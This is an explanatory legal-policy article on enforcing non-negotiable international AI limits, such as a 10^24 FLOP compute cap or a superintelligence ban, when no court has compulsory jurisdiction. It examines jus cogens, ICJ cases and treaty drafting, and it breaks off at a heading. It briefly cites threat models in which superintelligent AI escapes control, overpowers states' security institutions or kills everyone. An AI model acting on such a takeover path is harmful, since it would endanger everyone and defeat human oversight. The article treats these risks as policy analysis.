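# Enforcing non-negotiable limits in international AI agreements when no court can annul a violation

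## What a non-negotiable limit is and why no court protects it

A non-negotiable limit in an international agreement is a prohibition that the parties may not waive, trade away or relax by a later deal among themselves. Since 2025, researchers and campaigners have proposed several for artificial intelligence (AI). Some would forbid particular uses, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. The strictest would forbid anyone to build superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No international court can, on its own authority, strike down a deal that weakens any of these limits or order a state that violates one to stop. The limits therefore have to be protected by other means: a legal rule that overrides treaties, a treaty text that is hard to amend or leave, inspection, retaliation, exclusion from trade or, as a last resort, force.

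Domestic law has many limits of this sort. In Britain, for example, a worker cannot sign away her right to the minimum wage. If she accepts a contract for less, an employment tribunal ignores the clause and orders the employer to pay the difference. Lawyers call such a rule mandatory. It works because the tribunal can hear her claim without the employer's consent, and because officials will collect the money if the employer refuses to pay.

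### Void deals and broken promises

Suppose instead that the contract states the full wage but the employer pays less. The contract is valid and has no unlawful term to strike out, so the tribunal enforces it. An unlawful bargain and a broken promise are different wrongs with different remedies, and they are easy to confuse when the subject is a treaty.

International law makes the same distinction. Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule of general international law that states may not depart from even by agreement. Few rules have this rank, and whether an AI limit could acquire it is a separate question. Ordinary treaty rules are much weaker. If two states agree on a ban and later sign a treaty that contradicts it, the later treaty is valid and prevails between them, so by default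 the ban lasts as long as both want it.

A breach is conduct, such as carrying out a training run above the permitted size or turning away an inspector, and conduct cannot be void. Instead, the state is responsible for the breach, with consequences that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, set out in its 2001 articles on the subject. The state must stop the violation and make reparation. It also still owes the duty it broke, so it cannot loosen the limit by ignoring it. Reparation is harder, because restoring the earlier situation would mean deleting the forbidden model, and it is hard to prove that no copy remains.

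### Why no court fills the gap

The obvious candidate is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's principal court for disputes between states. It hears a case only if both sides have consented. A state can consent in advance to almost all disputes through a general declaration or to one kind of dispute through a treaty clause, or it can consent to a single case. The United States announced in 1985 that it was ending its general declaration, while Nicaragua was suing it. China and Russia have no such declaration. A lawsuit between the United States and China over an AI ban would therefore need a clause in the AI agreement.

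The International Court of Justice needs states' consent to hear a case, however grave the rule at issue. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over atrocities in eastern Congo, relying in part on the Genocide Convention, which sends disputes to the Court. Rwanda had joined the convention with a reservation excluding the Court's jurisdiction, and Congo argued that no reservation could stand in the way of a peremptory norm. In its February 2006 judgment in *Armed Activities (DRC v. Rwanda)*, the Court agreed that the ban on genocide is peremptory but held, by fifteen votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction to hear the case. Since even the ban on genocide does not give the Court jurisdiction without consent, a limit on computing power will not either.

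Under Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, either side in a dispute over whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm may take it to the ICJ alone if twelve months pass without a solution. Joining the Convention counts as consent unless a state enters a reservation, but the states most likely to lead an AI agreement are not bound by Article 66. The United States signed the Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. China entered a reservation against Article 66 when it joined in 1997. The Soviet Union also entered one, and Russia has taken its place.

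Even among states that accept Article 66, the procedure suits this problem badly because it begins with a notice from a party to the suspect treaty. If two governments have just made a treaty to weaken a ban, they are the parties to that treaty, and neither will send the notice because both wanted the ban weakened.

If a third state challenged a deal between two AI powers, the International Court of Justice would probably refuse to decide the case unless both powers had consented to its jurisdiction. Portugal tried something similar after Australia and Indonesia signed a treaty in 1989 to share the oil under the sea off East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In *East Timor* (1995), the Court accepted that self-determination is an obligation owed to all (*erga omnes*), which means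 that every state may complain of a breach. It still refused to decide the case because it could not judge Australia without first judging Indonesia, which had not consented.

The powers could write a court into their agreement. This would be better than nothing, since governments comply with many judgments, including unwelcome ones. But the parties can change any part of the text, so the same document that relaxes the ban could also delete the court clause. The two leading powers also have a poor record with international courts and tribunals. In 2004 the United States lost an ICJ case about Mexican nationals on death row, and a year later it left the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. China refused to take part when the Philippines brought an arbitration over the South China Sea under the law of the sea convention, and it rejected the 2016 award.

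The UN General Assembly can ask the Court for an advisory opinion without any state's consent. Such an opinion might embarrass two powers that had just relaxed a ban, but it would not bind them.

That leaves the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, and whose decisions bind every UN member. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from a permanent member, and the United States, China and Russia are all permanent members. The UN Charter makes a state abstain in its own dispute when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is taking enforcement measures. The Council is also supposed to enforce the ICJ's judgments. Nicaragua won its case against the United States in June 1986, and in October the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance.

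The Security Council can do more against a state that has no veto and no permanent member protecting it. It voted unanimously to sanction North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. But a permanent member can start protecting a state later. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions.

The leading governments also show no sign of wanting a stronger court. On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and issued a joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It calls state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" against abusing their jurisdiction. The declaration is aimed mainly at a criminal court that tries individuals, and it does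 not mention AI. But it is a joint written commitment to state consent by the three governments that have avoided being bound by Article 66. Anyone designing an AI agreement should assume that no court will have compulsory jurisdiction over it.

### What people have proposed and what governments have done

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. They asked governments to agree on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers define a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples include AI control of nuclear launch, weapons that kill without meaningful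 human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers do not endorse any specific red line and leave the choice to scientists and diplomats.

That definition covers how absolute the ban is, but not who may change it. A treaty could forbid something "under any circumstances" and also let its members amend that clause by simple agreement, which would make the limit strict but entirely negotiable. The organisers also call red lines "the lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. This makes it easier to get states to sign, but they can come to agree on less afterwards.

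A separate statement in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. A temporary ban can still be non-negotiable, provided somebody other than the states that want to resume decides when the conditions are met, but the statement doesn't name a body to do this.

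Governments have done much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, no foreign state is a party, and none of these promises sets a limit that another government could rely on.

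Four days earlier Washington and Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about ASI. Both texts commit the two sides to exchanging views on risks and benefits and provide a channel for reporting incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two sides had held a first session during trade talks that month, under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and would hold another before the end of November.

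The plans for that second session were modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent described the dialogue's purpose as sharing methods for testing AI systems and setting up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still treated the session as upcoming and suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Whether the session took place on the 27th and what it produced remain unconfirmed.

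The nearest thing to a limit came out of the Shenzhen summit. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account of the meeting, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi made the broader and vaguer statement that AI must always remain under human control. No written statement from the talks contains the military understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which decisions count or, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also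 said that he and Xi both favoured safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

If an understanding has no text or definitions, a court has nothing to apply and an inspector has nothing to check. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for deliberately informal talks, in which the two countries exchange technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and against anything resembling an arms-control deal. That may well be more achievable, but it would not produce any limit. VOA also reports Trump's declared opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", which suggests that Washington is not seeking one.

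### A compute cap between two states

No real agreement exists, so this section applies the mechanisms to a hypothetical one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed model. It is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and eventually open to the whole world. It would restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence and set a compute cap, an upper limit on the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers may use to train one AI system.

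The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The cap is below the existing frontier. Scher and colleagues cite training figures of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train new ones above the cap.

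The number of operations in a training run can't be observed from outside a building, so the draft also controls the hardware. Anyone holding more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022) must keep it in a monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision mode suited to AI, and a training run might use half of that. Sixteen chips would then reach the 10^22 threshold in about a week and the 10^24 cap in about two years. A small unmonitored cluster can therefore do some training that should have had approval, but it would take a very long time to break the cap.

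Scher and colleagues say that the parties may change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect. This makes sense because, as algorithms improve, training with the same 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable and perhaps dangerous model, so the cap may have to come down. To keep such changes quick, the draft gives control to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, and requires only a small number of states to agree. But a council that can lower the cap quickly can presumably raise it quickly too. It is hard to see how a limit could be both easy to tighten and protected from the states that set it, and the draft, at least in its general design, favors flexibility over that protection.

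The example used from here on borrows the 10^24 figure and simplifies the rest. States A and B lead the world in AI and have agreed on the cap with each other. State C, which makes equipment that every advanced chip factory needs, has not joined. State D has not joined either and wants to train above the cap. The limit can fail in four ways.

| Case | What happens | Could a deal be void? | Has anyone broken the agreement? |
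|---|---|---|---|
| Secret breach by a party | A trains above the cap in an undeclared data centre | No, there is no deal | Yes, A |
| Open breach or withdrawal | B announces that it will train above the cap, or gives notice that it is leaving | No | Yes, unless B leaves as the agreement allows |
| Agreed relaxation | A and B together raise the cap to 10^26 FLOP | Only if the cap has become a peremptory norm | Not if the cap is an ordinary treaty rule |
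| Prohibited development by an outside state | D trains above the cap | No | No, D never promised anything |

Even a judge with full powers could not help B against a secret breach until B found out about it. On the same assumptions as above, 1,600 hidden chips would reach the cap in about a week. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, around $500,000 for sixteen chips, they would cost about $50 million, which is not much for a government.

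When B announces a breach, everybody knows the facts, and A has to decide how it may respond and whether any response would change B's mind before the training run ends. Withdrawal is harder to deal with because B may be acting within its rights. The MIRI draft, like most arms-control treaties, includes terms for leaving.

Calling a limit "non-negotiable" is meant to stop the parties from agreeing to relax it, and such an agreement is the only case in which voidness could matter. It is also the case in which the usual enforcers have no reason to act. A and B inspect each other, and each is the state most likely to retaliate against the other, but both are content with the change. Any objection would have to come from C or another state excluded from the negotiations, and C has no court to go to. C's leverage is its equipment, which A and B must keep buying if they want to build more chips.

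D's training run breaks no promise, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. Yet it could defeat the purpose of the cap as thoroughly as A's cheating would. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted without worldwide enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft therefore provides for pressuring outside states and, if necessary, disrupting their projects. D has agreed to nothing, so A and B would need some legal ground other than its consent to take those measures against it.

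## Whether an AI limit can become a rule that no treaty may override

A peremptory norm would close two of the gaps in the compute-cap example. A and B could not agree to set it aside, and it would bind D even though D has joined no agreement. The bans on genocide and slavery already work this way. A limit on AI could do so only if states recognized it as peremptory, which they rarely do for any norm.

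### How a treaty becomes void

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm already in existence when the parties conclude it. Under Article 64, a treaty that was valid when made "becomes void and terminates" if a conflicting peremptory norm emerges later. Courts have seldom used either article. In 1993 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights considered a 1762 agreement in which the Saramaka people of Suriname had promised the Dutch that they would capture and return escaped slaves. The court remarked that even if the agreement had been a treaty, it would by now be void.

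The fullest guide to these rules is the International Law Commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022), a set of 23 conclusions with commentary. Under these conclusions, a treaty that conflicts with an existing peremptory norm is entirely void, and the parties cannot save any clause. If the norm emerges after the treaty, the clauses that do not conflict with it can survive, provided that they work on their own, that the conflicting clauses were not an essential basis of the parties' consent, and that continuing to apply the rest would not be unjust.

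Suppose A and B sign a treaty that raises the cap to 10^26 FLOP and also doubles the number of inspections. If the old cap was already peremptory, both the higher cap and the extra inspections are void. A and B must also undo, as far as possible, whatever they did in reliance on the conflicting terms, which would presumably mean deleting the models they had trained above the old cap.

### How a rule acquires that rank

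The International Law Commission sets a two-step test for peremptory norms, the rules that no treaty may override. The rule must already be part of general international law, which binds every state equally. States must then accept that nobody may depart from it and that only a later norm of the same rank can change it. Most peremptory norms began as custom, a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. They can also begin as treaty provisions or general principles of law, though the Commission found little practice of either.

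The acceptance has to come from the "international community of States as a whole". The Commission takes this to mean "a very large and representative majority", so no single government has a veto. Counting states alone is not enough, because the support must come from different regions, legal systems and cultures. Once the norm exists, it binds even a state that objected all along, though the same objection would exempt that state from an ordinary customary rule.

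Evidence of acceptance by states includes official statements, legal opinions, legislation, national court decisions, treaties and resolutions of international organisations. Votes against, abstentions and reservations all reduce the weight of a resolution or treaty. Scientists, companies and campaigners can provide context, but their support is not acceptance by states, so the signatures on the Global Call for AI Red Lines do not count towards the majority. The evidence must also show that states believe no treaty may override the rule, because a hundred governments could support a ban and still regard it as an ordinary rule that they might later change.

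The ban on torture passed this test easily. When the International Court of Justice called it peremptory in 2012, in a case between Belgium and Senegal, the court cited widespread practice, several universal instruments, the domestic law of almost every state, and governments' regular denunciations of torture in national and international forums. Abolition of the death penalty failed the test in *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), where an American appeals court noted that only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had abolished the penalty completely, and held that abolition was not even customary international law.

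In an annex, the Commission lists eight norms that it had already described as peremptory in earlier work:

- the prohibition of aggression
- the prohibition of genocide
- the prohibition of crimes against humanity
- the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war
- the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid
- the prohibition of slavery
- the prohibition of torture
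- the right of self-determination

The list is open to additions, but none of its eight rules forbids a technology. It omits the ban on developing biological weapons, although more than 180 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have joined the treaty that contains that ban. Governments have also been cautious about the Commission's work. When it reached the UN General Assembly in 2022, they could not agree on a response and postponed the discussion.

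### A superintelligence ban under the test

A ban on superintelligence fails at the first step because no treaty in force forbids building it. Individual governments may favour a ban, but probably well over a hundred would need to make statements treating it both as existing law and as law that no state may set aside.

The practice of the leading states points the other way. Lee (2026) reports in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* that the White House's position is that the United States must "win the AI race". Lee also sees some hope in China's recent safety framework, which emphasises controllable AI, but a government can want controllable AI and still want the most powerful AI it can get. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, sees no prospect of an arms-control agreement on powerful models, because Beijing would regard one as containment. Browne's view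 is a columnist's forecast, though nothing from the two governments' talks so far contradicts it.

Narrower limits have more support, but still far too little to become rules that no treaty may override. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes China, Russia and the United States as working together to prevent a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution that arranged consultations on such weapons but prohibited nothing. Human control over nuclear launch probably has the best prospects. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to it in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it together in November 2024. But in those statements, none of the four governments called human control a rule that binds everyone and that no treaty could change.

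### What happened with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest comparison for supporters of a peremptory AI ban, because their danger is obvious and most of the world has tried for decades to outlaw them.

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court found by eleven votes to three that neither custom nor any treaty contained a comprehensive and universal ban. Opponents of the weapons pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945. Nuclear powers replied that circumstances that might justify using one had not arisen, and they continued to rely on deterrence, which requires a willingness to use the weapon. The Court thought states were too divided for fifty years of restraint to count as evidence of a legal duty. It also discounted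 a long series of General Assembly resolutions declaring nuclear weapons illegal, because many states had voted against them or abstained.

The campaign then turned to a treaty. In July 2017, 122 states, nearly two-thirds of the UN's members, voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. More than seventy states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state has. In October 2018 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly declared that they would not sign the treaty and rejected any claim that it contributes to customary law. They meant the declaration to block the first step of the test, and it probably does.

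A superintelligence ban has neither a treaty nor a record of restraint comparable to those for nuclear weapons. But governments may find it easier to renounce superintelligence because no state has it yet, whereas the nuclear powers were defending arsenals they already owned and strategies built around them. The ban would lose this advantage as soon as one state built a superintelligence.

### Whether the danger is reason enough

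Supporters of a ban can answer that the usual test requires decades of practice, and there isn't time for that. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights condemned torture in 1948, and the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal called the ban on torture peremptory in judgments half a century later, in 1998. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the campaign website If Anyone Builds It, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, so any government that understood the threat would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it. If governments did so, the necessary practice might appear in a few years. But the argument assumes that governments will come to share this view of the threat, which most of them have not endorsed.

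Some legal scholars also dispute the Commission's premises. Haque (2022) explains what peremptory norms have in common by their moral function rather than by the ban on derogation. Parmar and Verma (2025), in *Positivism’s Eschewal of Naturalism in Jus Cogens*, object that the 2022 conclusions force a moral idea into a system built on state consent. They treat peremptory norms as an ethical minimum that binds states whether or not they agree. On either account, a rule against risking the lives of everyone on Earth looks like a strong candidate for peremptory status.

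In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that the prohibition on human conduct that could irreversibly damage the common ecosystem on which life depends is peremptory. *Above Every Treaty* observes that if all states accepted this reasoning, climate destruction would join genocide and slavery in the same legal category. The argument would also apply to superintelligence with little change, if human survival took the place of the ecosystem. But this is the opinion of one regional court. Three weeks later, in its own opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called certain climate duties obligations owed to all but did not call them peremptory.

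The Commission's commentary requires proof of both steps, however important the norm is. A moral theory can explain why a rule deserves peremptory status, but a government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous will reject both the rule and the claim that the theory supports it.

Although neither the United States nor China has a veto, their objections also carry particular weight. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice held that a new customary rule needs practice from the states whose interests it specially affects. For a limit on frontier training, those are mainly the states able to do such training. A technology capable of killing everyone arguably affects every state's interests specially, but the relevant practice is restraint, and not building superintelligence is very weak evidence of restraint when a country has no chance of building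 it.

The ban is also hard to define. Nobody can measure whether a system is superintelligent before it exists, so treaty drafters use proxies such as FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on If Anyone Builds It, gives best guesses for its numbers to make the text feel concrete. That is sensible in a treaty, but a cap that has to fall as algorithms improve cannot be a peremptory norm, because only another peremptory norm can change one. At most, states could make the general prohibition ("do not build superintelligence") peremptory and leave the cap as an ordinary rule for carrying it out.

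A permanent norm also fits badly with a temporary ban. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until AI development can proceed without the risks they describe. States could write that condition into the norm, but they would again have to settle who decides when it has been met. If they left the condition out, lifting the ban would require the same very large majority that created it.

These objections seem decisive for now. They would weaken if many states, including the leading AI states, ratified a treaty and those states then described its central prohibition as peremptory in their legislation and official statements. A peremptory norm might reinforce an AI agreement that already had broad support, but it cannot create that support.

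### Borrowing from norms that already exist

States could apply an existing norm instead of creating a new one for AI. A treaty to supply AI for selecting the victims of a genocide would already be void, as would a treaty to build a biometric system that enforces apartheid. The law forbids genocide and apartheid whatever tools states use.

Humanitarian law goes a little further, because its basic rules require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. If a weapon cannot be directed at soldiers at all, no treaty can authorise its use in war. But many autonomous weapons would be lawful in some settings and unlawful in others, so these rules do not ban them generally.

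The indirect route is much weaker for superintelligence. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and a laboratory that loses control of its system has no such intent. States' duty to prevent genocide arises only when they learn of a serious risk that somebody will commit it. Crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians, and aggression requires one state to use armed force against another. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that superintelligent systems could overpower countries' national security institutions, which would destroy self-determination. However, the norm on self-determination restrains states that deny a people its freedom. Governments would have to accept a new rule to extend it to research that might have this result by accident, and the route would then no longer be indirect.

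The 1996 opinion shows how far a court may go in deriving a ban from existing norms. After finding no specific ban on nuclear weapons, the Court applied humanitarian law and concluded that using them would generally be unlawful. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court could not say whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. It also did not decide whether the humanitarian rules were peremptory, because it had not been asked to. If existing norms could not produce an absolute ban on using nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to produce one on training an AI model, which by itself injures nobody.

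### Proposals for a digital jus cogens

Two recent articles propose a distinct place for AI in this area of law. Santiago López Rivera proposes a category called "Digital Jus Cogens" that would explicitly prohibit certain uses of AI, along with a UN oversight council, compulsory ethical impact assessments and an enforceable human veto over high-risk algorithmic decisions. His main concerns are autonomous weapons, mass surveillance by states, and the extraction of data from developing countries. Emily Voss of the University of Copenhagen prefers to apply existing norms through a "Digital Law of Humanity". She supports a Digital Geneva Convention that would bind both states and companies, and wants civil society groups to document violations.

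Both proposals deal mainly with the misuse of AI systems against people, where existing norms are already useful, and neither aims to limit how capable a system may become. A new category would not settle whether an AI limit can be peremptory, because states confer that status on particular norms and would have to accept each prohibition separately. The council, the assessments and the convention would need treaties, which their signatories could amend.

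Practising international lawyers have also begun to take up the subject. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology company leaders' warnings about its dangers. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group formed during the COVID-19 pandemic when official talks on cyber operations had stalled. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group produced several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 leading signatories, and it plans to address AI.

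A statement of this kind on AI could be drafted in months, far faster than a treaty. But under the Commission's conclusions, the writings of eminent lawyers are only a subsidiary means of identifying a peremptory norm. They can help a court or a foreign ministry interpret the evidence of what states accept. They would be most useful for explaining which AI uses existing norms already forbid, because there is evidence that states accept those norms.

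### Who decides that a deal is void

If a ban on superintelligence became peremptory, which is unlikely, it would still bind B after B left the cap agreement, and D would break international law by building a superintelligence. A could not excuse its own violation by pointing to B's, because the usual justifications for breaking international law do not apply to peremptory norms. Any state could complain, including C, and other states would have a duty not to recognise the results of a serious breach.

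Now A and B sign a treaty raising the cap to 10^26 FLOP. In theory, a conflicting treaty is void without anyone having to declare it so, but each government decides for itself whether there is a conflict, and A and B will say there is none. They can argue that the norm forbids superintelligence and that a 10^26 FLOP model is not superintelligent. Under the Commission's conclusions, a state should interpret a treaty as consistent with a peremptory norm as far as possible, which helps their case.

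C could use the procedure that the Commission recommends, which, unlike the one in the Vienna Convention, is open to any state. C would notify A and B in writing, state what it proposed to do, and wait at least three months, or less in cases of special urgency. If A and B objected, all three should seek a peaceful settlement. If they had found none after twelve months and A or B offered to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, C should not act until the dispute was resolved. A and B need not make that offer. If neither did, C could carry out its proposed measure, but only if the measure was within its own power, such as continuing to treat the old cap as binding in its dealings with them.

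The procedure is also slow compared with the technology. Under the earlier assumptions for an H100, 16,000 of these chips would complete a 10^26 run in about ten weeks. If A started the run on the day of C's letter, it would finish before the ordinary notice period ended.

Political pressure might work better than the procedure, but the history is discouraging. Orakhelashvili observes in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* that peremptory norms fall out of favour with the legal and political establishment whenever a major international settlement is in prospect. In 1979 the UN General Assembly declared that the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel were invalid in so far as they purported to determine the future of the Palestinian people, whose right of self-determination is on the Commission's list of peremptory norms. Egypt and Israel carried on, and their peace treaty survived. A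 settlement between the two leading AI powers would likewise tempt other governments to disregard a peremptory limit on AI, particularly if the settlement also lowered the risk of war between those powers.

A and B could also avoid the question by signing nothing. If each quietly exceeded the cap and neither complained, there would be no treaty for Article 53 to void. Both would still be violating the norm, but C would have to discover the violations before it could respond.

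## Closing a limit to amendment, expiry and withdrawal

States that cannot make a compute cap peremptory can still write a treaty that is hard to change or leave. Careful drafting can stop one party or a minority from loosening the cap, but all the parties together can still loosen it. This is a serious weakness when the agreement has only two parties.

### Reservations and side deals

Reservations are the simplest gap to close. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", by which a state joining a treaty tries to exclude or modify some of its provisions for itself. For example, a state might accept the cap except for military training runs. If the treaty does not address reservations, a state may make any that is compatible with the treaty's object and purpose, and another party that does not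 object within twelve months usually counts as having accepted it. One sentence prohibiting reservations closes this gap. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits them for all its articles and still has more than 190 parties.

Side deals are harder to prevent. Suppose the cap agreement has grown to forty members, and A and B then agree privately to let each other train up to 10^26 FLOP. Under Article 41 of the Convention, some of the parties may modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor forbids it, the change must leave the other parties' rights and duties intact and must not defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. A and B would almost certainly fail that test, since the other members gave up large training runs in return for the same restraint from them. An express ban on side deals is still worth including, because A and B could then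 not argue that their deal passes the test. The 1949 Geneva Conventions include such a ban. They allow warring states to make special agreements about prisoners and civilians, but not to reduce the protection that the conventions give.

Even an express ban does not make the deal void. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, the later treaty would govern A and B's dealings with each other, but they would still be responsible to the other thirty-eight members for breaking the earlier one. This improves on the two-party agreement, in which A and B could raise the cap together without wronging anyone.

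The parties can also change a limit without amending its text. Under Article 31, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later agreements and practice on what it means. If every party came to accept that a "training run" ends before reinforcement learning begins, the computing power used for reinforcement learning would stop counting towards the cap. Detailed definitions leave less room for this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the MIRI draft written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run.

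### Amendment by everyone

The strictest amendment rule requires every party to agree. A clause forbidding any amendment of the prohibition would not be stricter, because it would itself be part of the treaty and the parties could repeal it first. Article 54 also allows all the parties to end a treaty at any time by consent, whatever its text says about duration. Drafters can go further than unanimity only by giving outside states rights that the parties cannot revoke without those states' consent.

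How well a unanimity rule protects a limit depends on who the members are. If A and B are the only members, they can relax the limit with two signatures. If C is also a member, they need its consent too, though C might give it in exchange for guaranteed orders for its equipment. Each further member makes a relaxation slower and harder to negotiate, and harder to keep secret while it is being negotiated.

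The two versions of the MIRI draft differ sharply on amendment. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agrees by consensus. Other parties may send recommendations, which the Council may ignore. Scher and colleagues describe this as resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. That is true if only one of the two governments feels the pressure, since the other can block the change. In the book's version, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the others consider it, and every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A small state could therefore stop the two leading powers from weakening the ban or from fixing a flaw in it.

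### Treaties without an exit clause

A treaty can omit a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party then has no right to leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In August 1997 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN answered that it could withdraw only if every other party agreed. North Korea stayed, and in 2000 it submitted a report under the covenant. This was a modest success, since a government that ignores most of a human rights treaty loses little by remaining in it.

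Leaving withdrawal unaddressed would be risky for a compute cap. Arms-control treaties nearly always allow withdrawal, so B could argue that the parties must have intended to allow it here too. An express ban on withdrawal would be clearer, if states were willing to sign one.

B could also claim that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Article 62 accepts this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper on how a compute cap might end, suggests that these conditions might be met if an outside state gained a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. That seems doubtful, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would foresee that possibility. The International Court of Justice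 has also read the rule narrowly. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), it rejected Hungary's argument that the fall of communism, the project's declining economic value and new environmental knowledge allowed it to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube.

There may be no court to hear B's claim, so the drafters should weaken it in advance. They could state in the treaty that the parties expect algorithms to improve and states outside the treaty to advance. It would then be hard for B to argue that either was a surprise.

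### How exit clauses worked in practice

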